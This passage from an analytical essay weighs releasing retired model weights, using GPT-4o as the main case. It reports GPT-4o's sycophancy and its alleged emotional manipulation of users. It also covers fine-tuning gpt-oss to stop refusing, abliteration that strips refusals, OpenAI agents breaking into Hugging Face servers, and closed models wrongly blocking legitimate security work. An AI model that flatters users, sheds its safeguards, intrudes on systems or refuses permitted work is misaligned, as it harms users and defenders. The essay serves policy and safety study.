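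BlueBeba also accuses OpenAI of treating the model as obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away forever. OpenAI could believe both without contradiction, because a model can be too expensive to keep offering to a small number of users and still contain design choices a rival would like to see. It can also expose its developer to lawsuits long after it stops earning money.

### The case against a release

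In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to praise whatever users wrote, including plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted the answers had been overly supportive and insincere. It could withdraw the update because every copy ran on servers it controlled. If people had been able to download the weights, the faulty version would still be in circulation.

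OpenAI's staff knew about this difference before gpt-oss came out. The Decoder (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, explaining a delay by saying "This one can't be deprecated". Even in a July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights, Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

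The coalition chose the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which predates the April update, but the lawsuits concern more than the few days that update was in use. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and in November plaintiffs filed seven more cases together, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. If these allegations are even partly right, the problem is in the ordinary model that the campaigners want back.

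OpenAI also relied on a safeguard outside GPT-4o. In September 2025 users noticed that when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects with GPT-4o, a different model answered. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described this as a safety measure. Campaigners called the switch impersonation and started a petition against it. A downloaded copy of GPT-4o would not come with the second model.

OpenAI could try to build more protection into the weights through extra safety training, as Meta did for Muse Spark Open. But the campaigners want to preserve GPT-4o's warmth and its willingness to go along with the user. Safety training would have to change some of that, so the safer model may no longer be the one they miss. This seems harder to solve than the licence or the competitive value of the design.

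Some critics consider the campaign a warning sign. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one of them, Terre, argues OpenAI trained GPT-4o on human feedback in a way that made it flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions. He thinks it became so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. That may be true of some users, but people also protest when they lose something that really helped them, so the protest alone can't show why users wanted to keep GPT-4o.

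The testimonials have a similar weakness, because people who sign petitions or post in protest, like those who go to court, are not typical users. Damore's petition includes a caregiver who says their depression lifted and a teacher who used GPT-4o as an interpreter for mute students. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the week of the August removal and found that over 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion. None of this evidence shows what share of users benefited or were harmed.

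The commercial objection has weakened. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described gpt-oss as a way for OpenAI to publish a model while keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret, and releasing GPT-4o would reveal more. By late 2026, however, rivals could study several newer and stronger open models. They might still want to learn how GPT-4o handles speech, but the text-only version described in the #keep4o press release could leave much of that out.

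### OpenAI's silence and Anthropic's promise

OpenAI had not answered the campaign's requests for the weights by 11 October, according to QbitAI. The company has been more favorable to openness in its general statements. In early 2025, Altman said in a remark recorded by Willison that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights, though he added that a new strategy was not its highest priority. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that the company also signed the July letter. Neither the remark nor the letter commits OpenAI to releasing a former flagship, and it can support open weights by training separate models for the purpose, as it did with gpt-oss.

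There are two reasons to think OpenAI still has GPT-4o's weights. First, OpenAI says developers may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which would be impossible if it deleted every model on that date. Second, companies facing lawsuits in the United States generally have to keep relevant evidence, which could well include the versions of the model that the plaintiffs used. Neither commits OpenAI to keeping the weights permanently.

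In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly or used extensively in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records the answers. ITHome, which republished QbitAI's article, notes that Anthropic doesn't guarantee it will act on the answers. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users.

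Keeping the weights without publishing them would meet the campaign's third demand at almost no cost. Even a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up only 4 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The developer could still publish the weights later, and until then nobody else could misuse them without stealing them. But former users still couldn't talk to the model, and outsiders would learn nothing about its size.

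Outsiders also can't confirm that a company has kept its promise. The company could make later checks easier by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weight files now. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. If the company released the weights in 2035, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm the files hadn't changed since 2026. The hash wouldn't prove that the company still had the files, or that it had served those files to customers.

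### What a release would settle about GPT-4o

The weights would reveal GPT-4o's parameter count, which is now only guessed to be about 200 billion. They would also show whether the model is a mixture of experts, as Damore assumes in the petition without giving a source, and how much of the network is specific to images and sound. A text-only release could omit some of those parts, in which case its parameter count would be lower than the full model's.

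A release would also test the black-box methods on the kind of model they were designed for. Nikolić published a lower bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o while it was closed. A count of 80 billion would show that the method can fail on closed models, while 200 billion would support it.

Publishing the March 2025 version wouldn't establish the size of the other versions. OpenAI used the same name from May 2024 onwards, and the versions probably share a base model, but OpenAI could have replaced it with a smaller one. To check, researchers would need saved output from each version to compare with the published weights.

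They can still collect that output from the August and November 2024 snapshots until 14 January 2027. For most of the others, they depend on whatever people saved. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were on the same list of October shutdowns as the first GPT-4o snapshot. That month, someone on OpenAI's forum asked whether anyone had kept old answers from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but nobody had replied by mid-November.

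## Should companies release older generations?

The GPT-4o campaigners want one particular model released, but a company could make such releases a general policy. It would keep each model closed while it earned money, then publish the weights once a successor had replaced it. Musk has promised this for Grok, and Meta did something similar with Muse Spark Open. The usual argument for this policy is that an old model has little commercial value left and adds little to the harm that newer open models can already do.

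The claim about harm depends on how long a company waits after launching a model to publish its weights, and on the open-weight lag, which is the time it takes for any open-weight model to match a closed one. The company controls the first delay, but the second depends mostly on how fast its rivals work.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The third column shows each release date minus this lag.

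| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model first reached its score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

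Raschka also gives the lag as of 3 December 2026, which is 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Kimi's lag is longer than it was at release only because 29 more days had passed. It will keep growing by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so anyone quoting a lag should say whether it was measured at release or on a later date.

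Both methods probably understate the lag. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Closed models also improve in jumps, so the first one to pass an open model's score may pass it by a wide margin. The open model's level would then lie between two closed releases, and the method always measures the lag from the later one.

Other measurements give similar answers. Mozilla cites Epoch AI's average of about four months and calculates 4.4 months itself, using data from METR, a research organisation. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For closed models that length has doubled every 5.5 months by Mozilla's estimate, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can:

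2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at only 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's table gives some reason to doubt this, since its lags go up and down without shrinking steadily. Mozilla also calls its calculation a simplified reproduction.

The lag varies by task, too. In September, developers voting blind ranked Kimi K3 above the closed models at building websites. But Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work, which means that graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. On tasks related to hacking, the UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months. A company deciding whether a release is safe needs to know the lag for the specific dangerous skill, which a general index doesn't measure.

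### When an old model would add something new

By Raschka's measure, an open model caught up with GPT-4o more than two years ago. The table's date for Llama 3.1 405B, 13 May 2024, is the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o. OpenAI improved the model later, but even its last version is far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing GPT-4o now would give an attacker very little general ability that isn't already available.

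If Anthropic had published Claude Fable 5's weights on the day it replaced the model, Fable 5 would have become the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. The table implies that Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model in the comparison, had only matched a closed model from April. The first model in the table to pass Fable 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days after that replacement. A policy of releasing models when their successors arrive can therefore release a model two years behind the best open-weight models or one two months ahead of them.

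Companies now replace models so quickly that an "older" model can be only weeks old. Meta, for example, replaced Muse Spark 1.2 after four weeks. A rule meant to limit added risk should therefore compare the old model with the best open-weight model, not with its successor.

Comparing a new release with the best open model has a weakness when every developer does it. Suppose each developer may publish a model that is 5% more capable than the best open one, because the added risk is small. After 14 such releases, open models would be about twice as capable, though no single company's decision would have looked reckless. Releases therefore also need a fixed limit based on a model's absolute capabilities.

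### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse

OpenAI used both kinds of limit before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that someone would try to make the larger model dangerous, so they first tried to do so themselves. They trained the model to stop refusing requests. For biology, they rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

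The researchers then gave the altered model the tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model has "High" capability, the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. The model stayed below High in both fields and did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below High. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might raise the biological abilities of open models slightly but not substantially.

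A company could run the same tests on a retired model before deciding whether to publish it, but the tests have limits. OpenAI designed and ran them and had an interest in passing them, although it asked outside experts to review the work. It also had to guess how hard an attacker would try.

The result also reflects conditions in August 2025. People have since built better software for letting models use tools and carry out long tasks, and they can connect any downloaded model to it. They can also add training that the original developer didn't. GPT-4o, for example, answers without writing out its reasoning first, and DeepSeek made R1 by training an ordinary model to write out its reasoning before answering. A retired model may therefore become considerably more capable after its release.

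Defenders of release can reply that the same tools also improve Kimi K3 and every other open model, so an old model gains no advantage. That's a good reply to the worry about added risk, but it doesn't solve the problem with a fixed limit. A model that passed the test in 2025 might fail it with the tools of 2027, and by then nobody could withdraw it.

### What a company gives up when it publishes

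Even supporters of open weights accept that a release is permanent. A long delay reduces the chance of an unpleasant surprise, since by then millions of people have used the model and the company knows many of its faults. OpenAI had far more experience with GPT-4o at its retirement than with gpt-oss at its launch. But it gained that experience while it had filters in place and could ban users, so its records cover only how the model behaves under those controls.

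Once a company releases a model's weights, people can run the model on private computers, where the company can't monitor their requests. As CBS News reports, Anthropic found and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it could do so partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

Open-weight models keep their safety training when downloaded, but users often remove it soon afterward. One technique, called abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A search for the word on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. Some of these are surely copies of one another, but with so many available, removing refusals probably takes little skill or money.

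Extra safety training, like Meta's for Muse Spark Open, makes this harder but probably can't prevent it. A developer can do more by keeping dangerous material out of the training text, because a user would then have to teach the model that knowledge. The developer has to decide this at the start of training, which puts a retired closed model at a disadvantage compared with one designed for release. If its developer relied on filters around the model instead, changing that would require training a new model.

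### Whether a lag gives defenders time

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a more hopeful argument about the lag, which it puts at about six months. If closed models are aligned and open ones are dangerous, it argues, the closed models will have that time to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. The blog applies this argument mainly to AI systems that might act against people on their own. On 2 December 2026, the US government provided a good test of whether it also works for ordinary attackers.

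That day the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the agencies did not name the affected systems. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but expected the capabilities behind the discoveries to spread, including to criminals and America's adversaries.

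It is still unclear how serious the discoveries are. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. The Wall Street Journal's account, in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, cites an official who said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from the highly theoretical one Anthropic had published earlier that week. The official would not say which companies had come forward.

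So far this is how a warning period should work. Companies with closed models found the weaknesses first and told the government privately, and the government told everyone else to upgrade. If an open model had been the first able to find them, attackers could have started looking on the same day as defenders.

Defenders may have little time. If closed models available to the public on 2 December could make the same discoveries, open models would match them between early February and late May 2027, based on the lags Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo. If the discoveries came from unreleased models, defenders have longer. CyberScoop reported that in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance already expected advanced hacking capabilities to reach the general public within the year.

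Few large organisations can replace their cryptography in two to six months. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, and to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that such upgrades aren't always easy, cheap or quick. The NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor systems that can't be fixed immediately.

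Some of the damage also can't be repaired. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. If someone intercepted a medical record that a hospital sent in November 2026, upgrading the hospital's encryption in January would protect only the records sent after that. The stolen record would still have the old encryption, so a longer lag would only postpone the harm to that patient.

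The problem may be worse in biology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A six-month delay would then be almost useless. He presents this as a worry to test, not an established fact, but the mismatch in timescales is a strong objection to any fixed delay.

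Astral Codex Ten's author is less worried about human misuse because he expects governments to react strongly after the first serious incident. He argues that such incidents will start small because most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. He concedes that AI could go from doubling the effect of an attack to multiplying it a thousandfold so fast that no small incident comes in between. But a government that reacted to the first incident could stop only future releases, because it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

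Lagged release could still make use of the warning period if the delay depended on repairs instead of the company's product schedule. For example, a company that knew its retired model could find a weakness in common encryption would hold the weights until most users had upgraded. That might take two months or ten years, so the company couldn't promise a release date in advance.

### What the public would gain

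The case for release rests on its value to research as well as its low risk. Researchers could repeat an experiment on a retired model for as long as they liked once its weights were released, whereas a company can change or switch off a model it hosts. Existing open models are just as good for many questions, but anyone who wants to know why GPT-4o flattered its users, or whether black-box estimates of its size were right, needs information about GPT-4o itself.

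Supporters also argue that defenders need strong models of their own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' guardrails wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. The incident shows a drawback of relying on closed models, but Hugging Face managed with open models that already existed. A closed developer could also have solved the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted version of its model, which would have been newer than any retired one.

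The main commercial argument for releasing older models is competition. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights. Seven of the eight came from China. American companies that published their old models would give customers more choice at no further development cost.

Old closed models might not attract many of those customers, though. Newer open models tend to be cheaper to run for the same quality, and a company would still have to host whatever it downloaded. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, while 17% named poor performance. Publishing GPT-4o wouldn't solve the cost problem. It would appeal most to people who want that model in particular.

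### Where the companies stand

Companies have argued publicly about open weights in general, but hardly anyone has addressed retired models directly. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. It was dated 24 July, two days after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable. Its signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and ask for targeted laws against unlawful copying.

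*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. By early August it had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Closed developers gave up little by signing, because the letter includes no request that companies publish models they have chosen to keep closed. OpenAI, for example, can agree with all of it without releasing GPT-4o's weights.

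On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can also fail or be hacked in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open models let many more people look for faults. This is a convincing argument against relying on secrecy alone, but it's less convincing evidence that open models are safer, since finding a fault in a downloaded model doesn't fix the copies other people have.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks that banning legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing to stop criminals. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

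Amodei disagrees with the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and he wants tests before release to settle the question. Astral Codex Ten calls this position ambiguous, because if the industry is right that open models will have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, supporting only the harmless ones could amount to opposing the best ones. That reading goes a little too far, since Amodei also mentions research on making open weights safer and leaves open how the tests would turn out. But he doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails.

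On his terms, a model's age wouldn't matter. OpenAI could probably publish GPT-4o after testing, while Anthropic might have to keep Fable 5 closed for years, no matter how many successors it launched.

Mark Zuckerberg took the other side on 10 August, when he announced Muse Glimmer and promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* notes that Meta had cited safety concerns when it withheld the original Muse Spark's weights earlier in the year. In an essay, Zuckerberg called for removing hurdles to American open models and warned that even a one-month delay could put American leadership at risk. TechCentral.ie quotes him as preferring close cooperation with the government to "a rigid process and review timeline".

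He did accept one outside check. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models meet them. TechCentral.ie points out that Meta has a commercial interest in loose rules for open models, which would help it against OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is open to the opposite suspicion, that it favors strict rules because they would help it against Meta. These interests don't make either company's arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer test results to the companies' statements.

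### What American policy covers

The US government has looked at open weights several times since 2024 and has not restricted them. In a July 2024 report to President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, judged open models by how much risk they add compared with closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

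The Trump administration was more enthusiastic. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Companies could choose on what terms to take part, and "covered frontier model" had not yet been defined, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

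Officials previewed the definition to companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they don't plan to publish the framework, so what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The review lasts 30 days. Open models are exempt, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

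The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties. But the most important difference is that a company can correct a closed model after launch. If the government could test only one kind in advance, that would be a reason to choose the open kind. The exemption also may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

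With a lagged release, the government would first review the model as a closed system, with the developer's filters and monitoring in place. When the company published the weights a year later, the model would count as open but would no longer be state of the art, so under the reported definition nobody would have to review it again, even though this second release removes the filters. OpenAI's method for gpt-oss would be well suited to reviewing the model at that point, but current American policy would leave that choice to the company.

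Congress has so far concentrated on promoting American open models. Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a House subcommittee passed it five days later. The bill would require the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models, assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and publish comparisons between the two, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

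The bill would not require anyone to publish a closed model. Going by Evans's summary, a retired closed model would presumably count as an American open model if its developer published it. A government that wants alternatives to Kimi K3.1 Pro might therefore come to favor lagged release, though only a fairly recent model would be good enough to compete.

### Checking a model's size without publishing it

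A company would give up a lot by releasing a closed model just to reveal its size, and European law already requires most developers to record this figure. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the architecture and the number of parameters.

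The file should contain information that a weights release leaves out. Developers must describe their training data, including the number of data points, and state the computing resources and time they used for training. A regulator could use the file to calculate the training compute of Grok 3 or Muse Spark, which nobody can do from the weights alone.

The public can't read this documentation, however, because the Act protects trade secrets and regulators must keep what they receive confidential. A separate annex requires developers to tell companies that build on their models about the architecture and parameter count, with similar protection for secrets. The documentation is also the developer's own account, and the Commission is relying on that account unless it demands access to the model for evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that access and enforce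 these duties, and it can fine a company for supplying false information.

The Act's deadline leaves another gap, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. People have been guessing at GPT-4o's size since 2024, but OpenAI plans to shut down the last snapshots of the model in January 2027, so it may never have to document it.

A confidential audit would deal with the problem of trust. An auditor visiting the developer could count the parameters in the stored weight files within minutes. Most of the work would be confirming that the stored model is the one customers use, as in the audit suggested for Muse Spark. The auditor could then publish the total and active parameter counts and keep the rest secret.

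American lawmakers have proposed auditors with enough access to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 under which the largest developers would hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them access to company records, staff and systems. The audits would check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so they would have to be extended to cover parameter counts. Lawmakers have since split the draft into separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the idea of review by independent verification organisations. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it was still waiting for a committee hearing.

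An audited parameter count would even be enough to test the black-box methods. Li and Nikolić need a model they can query and a reliable figure for its size, and they can query a closed model through its service. If an auditor certified Grok 3's parameter count while xAI still offered the model, researchers could immediately compare it with Li's estimate of 2.1 trillion. An audit wouldn't help users who miss an old model or researchers who want to study its weights. But a company that considers releasing the weights too dangerous, or too useful to its rivals, would have a much weaker excuse for keeping a retired model's size secret.
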